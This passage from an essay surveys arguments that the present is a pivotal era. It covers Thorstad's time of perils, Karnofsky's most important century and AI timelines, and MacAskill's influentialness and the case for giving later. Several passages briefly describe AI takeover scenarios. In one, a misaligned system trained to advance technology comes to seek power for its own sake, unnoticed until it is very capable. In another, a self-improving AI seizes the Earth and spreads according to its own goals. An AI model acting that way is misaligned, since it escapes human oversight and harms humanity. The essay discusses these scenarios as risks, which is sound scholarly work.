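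Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. People who think existential risk is high mostly blame new technology, not consumption. In Aschenbrenner's model, technology also makes the safety sector more productive, so the result may not hold if technology is the main source of risk. Safety research can also create dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids could direct one towards the Earth, and Ord is among those who think developing such a system would be a mistake. The model also describes a society that allocates its resources in the best way. Real countries have an incentive to leave global safety to others, because each bears the full burden of its own efforts and receives only a fraction of the benefit.

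The result also depends on how quickly research can produce safety. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one contributor suspected, without having checked, that the important assumptions are that safety research reduces risk exponentially and does so quickly. If so, the model shows how wealth could end the time of perils if safety research is very productive, but not that it will be.

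Parfit expected the danger to fall because people would settle other parts of space. Sagan agreed, and thought that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring. Thorstad replies that settlements elsewhere would mainly protect us from natural disasters, which on Ord's figures make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a hostile AI system that had taken over the Earth. Once humanity had spread over many light years, the distances would give some protection even from such dangers, since a catastrophe in one star system might take years to reach the next. But that is many millennia away, and the table shows that little of the gain remains if the dangerous period lasts even fifty centuries. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad on this subject but shares the underlying worry. He doubts that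 dealing with one risk after another can save us in the long run, and suspects that humanity needs a more fundamental change.

Advanced AI might be such a change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) discussed how it could put civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage all the other risks, which would end the time of perils quickly. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because he says the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a large omission from the list of ways out, but Ord could not easily use it to defend his view, because AI is also the largest risk in Ord's estimates. An agent with that much control would amount to a lock-in, and if its values were bad enough, the time of perils would end in an existential catastrophe.

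## Karnofsky: this century could be the most important of all

Ord ranks AI as the largest of several risks, but Karnofsky considers it the main reason the present matters so much. His claim also covers only this century, about three-quarters of which remains, whereas Parfit and Ord describe much longer periods.

In *The Most Important Century*, the roadmap to his series of blog posts, Karnofsky (2021) says there is a good chance that people will develop technologies this century after which "humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events", and that this is our last chance to shape how that change happens. The new main force might be AI systems with goals of their own, or "digital people", conscious minds that run as software. He also thinks there is a good chance that whatever takes over will create very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

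Karnofsky finds it very unclear whether any of this would be good or bad. Either a lasting utopia founded this century or a takeover by hostile machines would confirm his thesis. Ord, by contrast, thinks our era matters because of the catastrophe it may bring.

In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky uses "most important" to mean that people living this century have the chance to affect huge numbers of future people, if they can understand the situation well enough to find helpful actions. He calls that a big "if", because many actions could turn out to help or to harm. He does not "just mean that significant events are going to occur". If an unstoppable asteroid ended civilisation in 2050, it would be the most significant event in history, but it would not make this the most important century in Karnofsky's sense, because nobody could have done anything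 about it.

His claim is therefore partly about influence, like MacAskill's. But it concerns what everyone alive this century can do together, and Karnofsky does not estimate how much good one more person or donation would do.

### Two senses of "most important"

Karnofsky distinguishes two senses of the phrase in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the human sense, this is the most important century for humanity because it gives humans their best opportunity to influence a future that will no longer be mainly theirs. The most important century for chimpanzees may likewise have been a past one, perhaps when humans were starting to emerge. In the bolder, galactic sense, this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. That would require enough of the values that will govern the galaxy to become fixed by 2100.

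Both senses depend on AI that can do scientific research, which Karnofsky calls PASTA. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he thinks the thesis has at least a 50 per cent chance of being true in the human sense and at least 25 per cent in the galactic sense, though he says these are only rough indications. In 2021 he put the chance of such AI arriving by 2100 at about two-thirds. Multiplying the figures gives at least one in three for the human sense and at least one in six for the galactic sense. Elsewhere in the series he gives a slightly lower range, 15 to 30 per cent, for the thesis being true in one sense or another, so he means the "could" in his claim literally.

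One objection is that earlier centuries must have mattered at least as much, since they produced this one. Without the Industrial Revolution, there would be no AI. Karnofsky replies that the effects of what people did in past centuries were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions close to the transition. For example, a fifteenth-century printer may have changed the modern world enormously, but he could not have aimed at any particular result.

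Karnofsky also allows that several such claims can be true at once. Someone living through the Scientific Revolution might have said they were in the most important millennium. If digital people run a civilisation by 2080 and experience far more in a year than we do, one of them might speak of the most important decade, and a more advanced successor might speak of the most important day. These claims are compatible because the shorter periods fall within the longer ones.

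Karnofsky doesn't insist on the word "most". He chose the phrase "most important century" largely as "a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be", and says that if something even more remarkable happens in five billion years, his general idea will still have been importantly right. In a forum discussion of *The Most Important Century*, an animated version of the argument, a reader asked whether our choices would change if this turned out to be only the seventeenth most important century. A researcher trying to make AI safe would carry on as before, but a donor thinking of saving her money for a later century would want to know whether any of the sixteen more important ones were still to come.

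### From automated research to a lasting civilisation

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky defines PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") as AI, whether one system or a collection, that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. He thinks something narrower than artificial general intelligence would be enough to do this.

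He suggests that people could build it by the methods that already produce other AI systems. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves and adjusting its internal connections slightly after each game. Similarly, some systems could learn to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge the results, and others to manage the rest. Karnofsky imagines many systems, each built for its own purpose, that together eventually do all the parts of research that require a human. He does not particularly expect anyone to do all this in a single deliberate project.

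Karnofsky next argues that for most of history economic growth reinforced itself, because more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. Cold Takes illustrates this with eight people and eight units of food. Each person has one idea that raises food production by half, so production grows by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26, and can feed 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. In the example, the eight people would eat far better but would still have only eight ideas.

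PASTA would restore the loop because software is easy to copy. More resources would allow more AIs to do research, and their ideas would lead to more resources and cheaper ways to make such AIs. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that computers were not yet having this effect because innovation still depended on people, whose numbers grow slowly.

Growth of this kind is faster than exponential. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years, however large it gets, but in a self-reinforcing loop each doubling can make the next one quicker. Suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from 35 years, the doublings take

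35 + 17.5 + 8.75 + … = 70 years,

so an infinite number of them would fit into 70 years. No real economy can become infinite, so something must stop the process first. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky co-founded, fitted a curve to the whole of economic history and found that it reached infinity this century. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, takes this to mean that we would see the fastest growth possible before the economy hit its limits. He acknowledges a debate about whether Roodman fitted the right shape of curve.

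It is less clear that automating research would set off such an explosion. People have already automated much of science, including most calculation and simulation, without an explosion in growth. They could automate the rest at a similar pace, over several decades.

One reason to expect a sharper change near the end of automation is that the work people still have to do limits the overall pace of research. If machines did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Automating 99 per cent would raise the limit to a hundred times, and automating everything would remove it. Other limits would remain, since a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years whoever designs it. In an online discussion of the series, Karnofsky said he believed a high enough degree of automation would bring dramatically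 faster progress than ever before, but that this was not self-evident and the series had not tightly proved it.

An explosion in growth would not by itself make this century decisive, because later generations might reverse its decisions. Karnofsky's claim therefore also depends on early decisions lasting, whereas Parfit's and Ord's claims depend on the danger declining after the period they describe.

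He describes two main ways this could happen. The earliest digital people could quickly make many copies of themselves, so their characters and the virtual conditions they lived in might matter for a very long time. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* adds that designers could make a virtual environment reset itself whenever society changed in a way they wanted to prevent, such as when a particular religion gained or lost dominance.

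The alternative is misaligned AI, whose objectives are incompatible with human interests. Karnofsky imagines a system that people are training to advance technology. When it succeeds, it often gains control of more electric power, so it comes to seek electric power for its own sake. Nobody notices this until the system is very capable. It might then spread through the galaxy in pursuit of a goal that no human chose.

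Either outcome would be a lock-in. Karnofsky considers both possible, which is presumably part of why he thinks the claim is only half as likely to be true in the galactic sense as in the human sense.

Even someone who accepts every step can doubt that this century is the *most* important. Suppose AI causes a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, but nine more of that size follow before a permanent galactic civilisation forms. Each might have its own decisive century, and ours would be only one of ten candidates. This objection is serious for the galactic sense but weaker for the human sense, because humans would have little say in later revolutions once they had stopped being the main force in events.

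### How long growth can last

Karnofsky also gives a reason for thinking the present unusual that doesn't depend on AI. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for only a couple of centuries, though this seems normal because it has lasted longer than anyone can remember. He argues that growth this fast can't go on for much longer by the standards of human history.

After *n* years of growth at 2 per cent, the economy is 1.02ⁿ times its present size, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times after 8,200 years. Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high figure for its mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. The result is about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, so after 8,200 years each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. After 10,000 years the economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, and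 each atom would have to support nearly 20 million billion economies the size of today's.

Even this is generous, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so people could reach only a small part of it in 10,000 years. Karnofsky also cites a similar calculation in which energy use growing by 2.3 per cent a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

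Some readers objected that an economy can become more valuable without using more matter, since a good film uses no more atoms than a bad one. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with extremely generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of your life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a year in which every second is that good. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. After 10,000 years, each person's year would have to be about 300 million times better still.

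(Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150 years, mainly because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year. At 2 per cent growth a factor of ten takes only 116 years, so mistakes of this size make little difference.)

Karnofsky does not claim to have proved that such growth is impossible. But anyone who expects it to continue has to imagine beings whose experiences are unfathomably better than ours, a change as radical as any he predicts. In the online discussion of *This Can't Go On*, one commenter agreed that growth must have limits and cited a paper he had co-written that argues for them on more fundamental grounds.

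If growth cannot continue at its present rate, it may slow down, collapse in some disaster, or accelerate until it reaches its limits. Accelerating growth would reach those limits much sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for only about 20 years.

Discoveries show a similar pattern to growth. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science begins in 4 million BC, yet 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky concedes that works like this may favour the recent past, but thinks the general impression is accurate.

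From the limit of 8,200 years, Karnofsky concludes that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. (There could be more than 80 if long declines came in between.) This claim is much weaker than his thesis, because it is equally true of the next century and would be true of the one after that if growth continued. Fast growth is also not the same as importance. Someone who expects growth to fade over the next hundred years could accept all of Karnofsky's arithmetic and conclude that the eventful part of history is ending.

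### Why every view is "wild"

Karnofsky was sceptical of claims like this for many years. He says the biggest reason was probably that they seemed too "wild". It seemed very unlikely that we live at such a special time, and much more likely that anyone who says so has delusions of grandeur. He eventually decided that every alternative was wild as well.

Karnofsky considers a "conservative" view, on which humanity will one day settle the galaxy, but not for another 500 years, or even another 100,000. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and he estimates that filling the galaxy would take about 1.4 billion more years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft. On a one-metre line representing the history of the universe so far, 100,000 years would take up less than a hundredth of a millimetre. So on the conservative view too, we live at the very beginning of the brief period in which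 a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. We would be among the first of a vast number of people, and of the galaxy's hundreds of billions of stars, ours would be the one whose inhabitants spread to the rest.

The "sceptical" view is that none of this will ever happen. Space settlement may be impossible, people may not want it, another species may stop us, or we may destroy ourselves first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 per cent. But he would feel "very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely, because that would require great confidence about the limits of technology and the choices of people in the distant future.

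He connects this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. According to the best analysis he knows of, the likeliest explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. If so, our species has already taken the hardest steps towards a galactic civilisation. Karnofsky says he would change his mind if we found signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, because that would suggest that something generally prevents civilisations from expanding and would probably prevent ours.

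Extinction is the least wild way for the sceptics to be right. Species die out all the time, so it would be unremarkable if ours did too. The best reply on Karnofsky's behalf is that he is arguing against certainty. It would be strange to be sure now that humanity will die out before leaving the solar system, even though it would not be strange if that happened.

This argument supports the idea that we live in a special era, but it does little to show that this century is special. A period of 100,000 years contains a thousand centuries, so someone who knew only that the decisive one was among them would give ours a probability of one in a thousand. Karnofsky acknowledges that the conservative view "doesn't have the same urgency for our generation in particular", but he also says that in the scheme of things it is the same as his own. The two views look the same on a chart of the galaxy's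 whole history, but they are very different for someone deciding what to do in the next thirty years.

The argument is more useful as an answer to people who dismiss Karnofsky's thesis only because it makes our time special, because most of them already believe something that makes it very special. They can still object that his thesis requires our time to be even more special. Someone whose raffle ticket is among the last thousand in the drum, out of many millions sold, has been very lucky but should still expect to lose.

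If the decisive century comes while growth is still fast, the limit on growth further reduces the number of candidates, from a thousand centuries to about eighty. Karnofsky needs a forecast about AI to single out this century from those eighty.

### When the AI might arrive

In *AI Timelines* (September 2021), Karnofsky drew on several sources to estimate the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. By "transformative" he means powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and he has PASTA in mind specifically.

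In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky discussed a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, which he found consistent with his own view but not very informative. Researchers who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median answer of about 2061. Others, who were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave about 2138. Since the first should quickly lead to the second, Karnofsky concluded that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions.

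He relied most on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which uses what he calls the biological anchors method. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone would be able to afford it. Another Open Philanthropy report was based only on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded.

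| Basis of the estimate in 2021 | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Past effort and investment alone | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | more than 10% | 50% | about 67% |

The report on past effort gives a much lower figure than the others, 20 per cent for 2100. Combining this with Karnofsky's conditional estimates gives the thesis a probability of at least 10 per cent in the human sense and 5 per cent in the galactic sense. Karnofsky still found the report encouraging because it showed that the history of AI research is too short for early success to be very surprising. He also argues in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, that the burden of proof for such forecasts should not be too high.

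Many of these reports came from Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky disclosed that he was its co-chief executive. Outside experts reviewed the main ones and sometimes had significant disagreements, but he says they never found that a report contradicted a clear consensus. No such consensus existed, because no academic field studied the question. Karnofsky thought waiting for a consensus would be a mistake, since transformative AI might arrive first.

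Since then many forecasters have come to expect such systems much sooner. The online essay *Broad Timelines* describes how the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell over five years from about 50 years until artificial general intelligence to about 5. In July 2026 the site's forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In a forum discussion of the essay, one contributor gave a 25 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. FutureSearch, whose forecasters worked on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, expects a takeoff driven by automated research to take much longer than the scenario suggests. Karnofsky has continued to write about the "most important century", including advice on how governments could help with it. According to the podcast page for *The most important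 century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other preparations for highly advanced AI. Earlier timelines make one part of his thesis more likely, that PASTA will arrive this century. But even if that were certain, his minimum probability for the human sense of the claim would rise only from one in three to one in two, because it would still be uncertain what would happen after PASTA arrived.

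### Is the thesis too vague?

Several readers have complained that Karnofsky's exact claim is unclear. He never defines a measure of importance for comparing this century with the fifteenth or the thirtieth. His explanation of the human sense mixes definition with evidence, because it defines the most important century by what he thinks will happen in this one. "Transformative AI" is also loosely defined. Computers have arguably changed the world since 1940 as much as steam and factories did between 1760 and 1840, so a strict reader might say that transformative software already exists.

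Critics add that the claim changes as the series goes on. It begins as a claim about this century, becomes one about the next 100,000 years in the argument that every view is wild, and ends as a call to take the stakes seriously even if "most" is wrong. A reader who agrees with each part may come away believing the strongest version, which none of the parts establishes. Details such as digital people and galactic settlements add to this effect by making the story more vivid, even though each additional event it requires makes it less probable.

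Much of this is fair. In reply to a similar complaint online, Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was quite vague, but said it pointed at something important and that he had not seen a better way of pointing at it. The best defence is that he did supply most of what his critics ask for, though late in the series and in scattered places. Across his posts, he claims that PASTA will probably arrive this century. If it does, he sees at least an even chance that it will end humanity's time as the main force in events, with this century as humanity's best chance to shape what follows. He also sees at least a one in four chance that it will lead to the values of a galactic civilisation being fixed this century. People can and do dispute each claim separately. His argument that every view is wild does not have to establish any of them, because he uses it to answer people who would reject them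 all without examining them.

This defence does not supply the missing measure of importance. Karnofsky calls this century the "best opportunity" humans will have to influence what comes after them, but he gives no way to compare it with a past century in which people knew less but had more time, or a future one in which they might still share power with AI. The thesis can still turn out false. If people are still running the world in 2100, with AI as one of their tools, the transition will not have happened this century and Karnofsky will have been wrong in the human sense. The galactic sense is much harder to check, because in 2100 a civilisation that will last billions of years may look just like one that will collapse in 2300.

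## MacAskill: the claim that we are among the most influential people ever

MacAskill offers the measure that Karnofsky's thesis lacks. He designed it to help answer whether people who want to do as much good as possible should spend their money now or invest it so that somebody can spend more later. HH interests him mainly because it would be a reason to spend now.

### The case for investing

MacAskill thinks longtermists should invest their money unless they find a good reason not to. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting a few centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future they could affect. Over 200 years, growth at 5 per cent would multiply their money about 17,000 times. They would leave it to younger people who share their values, and those people might do the same.

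The figure of 17,000 exaggerates the gain if doing good becomes more expensive as the world gets richer. MacAskill therefore also gives a figure for the fund's share of the world economy, which becomes about seven times as large in 200 years if the fund's return is one percentage point higher than the economy's growth rate. A fund that buys medicine at an unchanging price would benefit from the full 17,000-fold growth, but one that competes with other rich donors for political influence might benefit only from the sevenfold increase.

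The economist Philip Trammell, whose work MacAskill draws on, argued for waiting to give in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'*. He thinks the present is unlikely to be the best time to give, just as the first needy stranger you pass in the street is unlikely to be the person your money could help most. He also expects people in the future to know more about how to do good.

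Trammell uses land to illustrate how cheaply patient people can buy influence over the future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent as much as buying the land. Someone who buys the land and sells such a lease therefore pays about 10 per cent of the price to control what happens there after the lease ends.

He thought patient donors should save their money until they were much richer, or until a crisis came with unusually long-lasting effects. His advice did not change when Covid arrived, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were willing to spend on it.

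In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) adds a strategic reason to wait. He models two funders of the same public good, one of whom gives less weight to later benefits. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient funder pays for everything after it. The patient funder holds back because, by his standards, the impatient funder is already spending too much too early.

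The interviewers object that a war or financial collapse could destroy a very long-term fund, its trustees could start to serve their own interests, or humanity could die out before anyone spends the money. How much these risks matter depends on whether the relevant measure is the fund's size or its share of the economy. With a 1 per cent chance of losing the fund each year, its expected size after 200 years is still about 2,300 times the original, but its expected share of the economy does not grow.

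Another objection is that the best opportunities may not last. Trammell (2020), in *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, describes the hinge as a time with high-impact opportunities that will soon vanish. If people can prevent a permanent disaster only now, a much larger fund in 200 years could not prevent it. MacAskill's measure is meant to show whether today's opportunities are good enough to outweigh the growth of the money.

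### What influentialness measures

MacAskill explains where influentialness fits in Trammell's basic model of philanthropy. There, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much she spends, how quickly returns diminish as she spends more, and a scale factor for how good the opportunities are. The scale factor is influentialness. (Trammell called it "hingeyness", but MacAskill worried that this sounded too unserious.)

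With the standard function that Trammell uses for diminishing returns, spending a sum *x* at time *t* does an amount of good equal to

*s*ₜ × *x*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ),

where *s*ₜ is the scale factor and γ is higher the faster returns diminish. (The formula takes a different form when γ is 1.) If γ is zero, every pound does the same amount of good, so spending everything now beats spending it all in 200 years only if the present is more than 17,000 times as influential. If γ is one half, a fund 17,000 times as large does only about 130 times as much good, and the present needs to be only 130 times as influential.

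Strictly, MacAskill assigns influentialness to a person at a particular time. A farmer in the rural Central African Republic may have no access to this decade's best opportunities for protecting the future, so whether this is the most influential time makes no difference to what she should do. A donor who allows for such differences can use the model to decide whom to give to as well as when.

Influentialness depends on what people can do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but chose not to. He counts this person as highly influential, even though they did not change history.

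Influence also depends on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer could have shaped the whole future of humanity but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not particularly influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into enormous expected value. In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he suggested that people at most of history's turning points were in a similar position. He thought some founders of the United States might be exceptions. John Adams, the country's second president, believed that its institutions would last for thousands of years and that it was therefore vital to begin them correctly.

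We might not be influential, either because we have no unusually good opportunities or because we do not understand the ones we have. People in the future could have worse opportunities than ours and still be more influential if they know sufficiently more than we do.

We calculate expected value with our own probabilities, even when we are considering people who will know more than we do. Suppose the right decision about a sum of money is worth 1 unit of good and the wrong one is worth nothing. You think you have a 60 per cent chance of deciding correctly and somebody in the future will have an 80 per cent chance. Spending the money yourself has an expected value of 0.6, and passing it on has an expected value of 0.8. Passing it on is therefore better, as long as doing so loses less than 0.2 units of good.

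The same reasoning applies if the future person may have different options. Suppose your best option is worth 1 unit, and theirs is equally likely to be worth 2 units or half a unit. Theirs is worth 1.25 units on average, so passing the money on is better. If the chance of the better option is only one in ten, the average falls to 0.65 and spending the money yourself is better. MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to treat future people as machines for converting resources into good outcomes.

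Only direct spending counts towards influentialness. If investing counted too, and investments grew reliably, earlier generations could always do more good than later ones, because they could pass on a larger sum for the later generation to spend. A measure that included investing would therefore not help anyone decide whether to invest.

### From the most influential time to the most influential people

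The claim in MacAskill's 2019 post was that we are living at the most influential time ever. He had the impression that many longtermists he knew would give this a probability of more than 30 per cent if "time" meant a century. To compare two times, he asked at which one you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist, who would have to spend it on direct work. He suggested a megajoule of usable energy as the unit, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

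By this measure, a less eventful century can be more influential. MacAskill pointed out that the twentieth century may have mattered more overall than the seventeenth, but that one altruist might have achieved more in the seventeenth because only a fifth as many people were alive.

Ord replied in the comments, mainly to dispute MacAskill's choice of prior. He also argued that it was better to count people than centuries, since about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. MacAskill accepted that there was a strong case for counting people and proposed to consider instead the claim that "I am among the (say) 100,000 most influential people ever". He noted that more populous centuries are more likely to be important but also harder for any one person to influence.

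MacAskill gave the claim its final form, HH, in the 2020 chapter. He says nothing significant depends on the vagueness of "among the very most influential", which could mean that you and I are among the million most influential people.

If being "among the most influential people ever" means being in the top million, "we" cannot be everyone alive, because at most one in 8,000 of today's roughly 8 billion people could qualify. Unlike Parfit's "we", MacAskill's has to be a small group, presumably altruists with money or time to spare and some understanding of the long-run future. HH could therefore be true of this group even if it is false of almost everyone they know.

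HH also compares us with people to whom today's altruists cannot pass on money. Nobody can send money to the past, and it may be impossible to send it a million years into the future. MacAskill therefore also considers Restricted-HH, the claim that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years. That group would include somewhere between billions and hundreds of billions of people, while HH would cover trillions upon trillions if humanity settles other stars.

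He finds this version much more plausible than HH but also rejects it, partly because most of the reasons for thinking our time special apply equally to the next few centuries. He also warns against being certain that 1,000 years is the limit. A fund that lasted longer might own a significant fraction of the world's wealth, so even a very small chance of that could have great expected value.

### Why "enormously influential" is not enough

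MacAskill doesn't accept the weaker claim that this is an enormously influential time as a substitute for HH. In the 2019 post, he observed that, before considering the evidence, we are only ten times as likely to be in one of the ten most influential times as in the single most influential one. He also thinks some popular views about AI imply HH, so anyone who accepts only the weaker claim must reject those views.

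His practical reason is that longtermists can save their resources if a more influential time is coming. This reason is strongest for a donor whose money is too small a share of the total to bring diminishing returns, who should put everything into whichever time offers the most good per pound, after allowing for growth. Longtermists as a group may do better to divide their spending between periods, so how influential the present is matters to them even if another time is more influential.

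For example, suppose that each doubling of spending at a given time does the same amount of extra good (γ = 1). Suppose also that the only reason to discount the future is a constant risk of extinction equal to Ord's one in six per century. In Trammell's model of a single spender, the best plan is to spend about 0.18 per cent of the fund each year, whatever the interest rate. The spender would use about 7 per cent of the original fund, with the interest it earns, over the next 40 years.

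If those 40 years were 13 times as influential as any later time, their share would rise to about half, and if they were 100 times as influential, to about 88 per cent. An even more influential later period would reduce these shares, but not normally to zero.

### Two worldviews that would support HH

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that might lead someone to believe this is the most important period in history. One is the time of perils view, which Ord defends. The other, which MacAskill calls the value lock-in view, is that people will soon invent a technology that lets those alive at the time impose their values on the rest of the future.

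The time of perils supports HH only with several further assumptions. The danger must fall eventually, as Ord expects, but it must also not be greater at some later time, because that time might then be more important. Most importantly for MacAskill, people must be able to do an unusual amount to reduce the danger now. If extinction were likely but nobody could do anything about it, he says, the time of perils would be of historical interest only. One reason for optimism, suggested in the 2019 post, is that so few people work on the problem that each additional person might achieve a lot.

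HH also includes the claim that a vast number of people will live in the future. Mogensen points out that if we knew HH to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because we would know that humanity was going to survive. That is an odd consequence for a claim about the hinge of history. A believer in the time of perils can at most say that HH will probably turn out to be true if people act wisely, which is roughly how MacAskill put it in a later note to the 2019 post.

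MacAskill associates the value lock-in view mainly with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their story, people build an AI system that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so within days or weeks it might become more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It could then take over the Earth and use the resources of every star system it could reach. It would use them according to people's preferences if they had aligned it with human values, and otherwise according to its own goals.

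On this view, almost everything important is settled within a few decades or a century. MacAskill graphs the resulting influentialness over a million years as a nearly flat line with a single spike at the present. He adds in a footnote that this is an approximation, since people before the lock-in could also be very influential if they prevented extinction or shaped the values of those who came next.

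AI is the usual example, but MacAskill also describes a more general version of the view, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. In this version, the decisive moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motivations of the next, perhaps through genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing. MacAskill quotes C. S. Lewis, who imagined something similar in *The Abolition of Man*, where one master generation in the hundredth century AD breaks free of its ancestors and controls all its descendants.

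Lewis's choice of date shows that someone can be sure value lock-in will happen once, and will settle nearly everything, while expecting it 8,000 years from now. To reach HH, they must also believe that it is coming soon and that people alive today can affect it and know how to. Bostrom is cautious about timing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he gave machines a fairly sizeable chance of matching human intelligence by the middle of this century, but thought they might do so much sooner or much later.

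The post lists other events that could have a similar effect, such as a final world war, the victory of one religion over all its rivals, or the founding of a world government. It also discusses the settlement of other star systems. If nations sold the rights to these systems, and most buyers cared little about profits thousands of years away, patient altruists might acquire enormous influence for little money. MacAskill compares this to the United States buying the Louisiana territory for $15 million, about $250 million in today's money. If such a sale happens, people with savings then may be far more influential than anyone alive now.

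### Mogensen's doubts about the definition

Mogensen accepts that MacAskill has made the debate more rigorous, but he finds important ambiguities in the definition of influentialness. One is whose beliefs count. An expected value depends on somebody's probabilities, and MacAskill says they are ours. Yet he also says that ignorance keeps the hunter-gatherer from being influential.

To see the difficulty, suppose a man is standing in front of a safe whose three-digit combination we know and he doesn't. By our probabilities, entering the right number has a very high expected value, and nothing prevents him from entering it. So it seems that he *can* do a great deal of expected good, and that his ignorance only prevents him from knowing it. Mogensen makes a similar point about moral mistakes, which make people less likely to choose the best option but still leave it open to them.

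Mogensen considers a fix, which he credits to an anonymous referee and Ben Eggleston. The fix is to measure the amount of good that people would have done if they had tried to do the most good.

1. Imagine that the person is trying to do as much good as possible.
2. Use the person's own factual and moral beliefs to work out what they would choose.
3. Use our beliefs to work out the expected value of that choice.

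The man at the safe would have to guess, and we would give him one chance in a thousand. The hunter-gatherer would probably choose something with little effect on the distant future. Mogensen thinks the repair fits the way MacAskill uses the term. But it requires some invention, as one commenter on the 2019 post had already noticed. Most past periods had no community of longtermists, so we have to imagine one, and the result depends on what else we change.

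The repair is not enough because it leaves out the restriction to direct spending. Someone in the past who wanted to do the most good might have decided to invest. We could instead imagine that they wanted to do the most good *through direct spending*. That is a strange goal, but Mogensen does not think this is a fatal problem. He mainly objects that he does not know what counts as direct spending.

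MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment. Mogensen asks whether using money to recruit them, or using time to make existing altruists more powerful, also counts. It would be natural to say that both do. Yet when MacAskill discusses past opportunities for direct spending, he includes shaping a society's values for a long time, perhaps through its religious institutions. This doesn't strictly contradict counting recruitment as investment, since persuading people to abolish judicial torture improves their values without necessarily making them impartial altruists. But Mogensen sees no obvious reason to count recruiting impartial altruists as investment and improving people's values in other ways as direct spending.

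MacAskill cannot define investing as using resources for distant benefits rather than an immediate payoff, because longtermists do almost everything for distant benefits. Under that definition, a longtermist who paid for work to prevent a pandemic next year would be investing, because she would be doing it mainly for the people who might live over the next million years. Every longtermist would therefore favour investing, whether or not HH were true.

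A better line might depend on who decides how best to do good. If I save money or recruit an altruist, I leave that decision to somebody else, whereas if I help to prevent a pandemic, I have made it myself, however distant the benefits are. This would classify most of Mogensen's examples sensibly, including recruiting altruists. It would still leave difficult cases, such as founding a new field of research, which does some good directly and also gives later altruists more to work with.

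Mogensen also questions what we should compare. By a more influential time, MacAskill could mean one when direct spending does more good than at other times, or one when direct spending has a larger advantage over investing. Mogensen thinks MacAskill relies on the first meaning, although someone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know about the second.

Suppose that a pound spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1900 and 10 in 2000, and will do 100 in 2100. Suppose also that after growth, theft and war, an invested pound is worth an average of ten pence a century later. A pound invested in 2000 will then do an expected 10 units of good in 2100, as much as if it had been spent in 2000. A donor in 2000 therefore has no reason to wait, even though influentialness rises tenfold every century.

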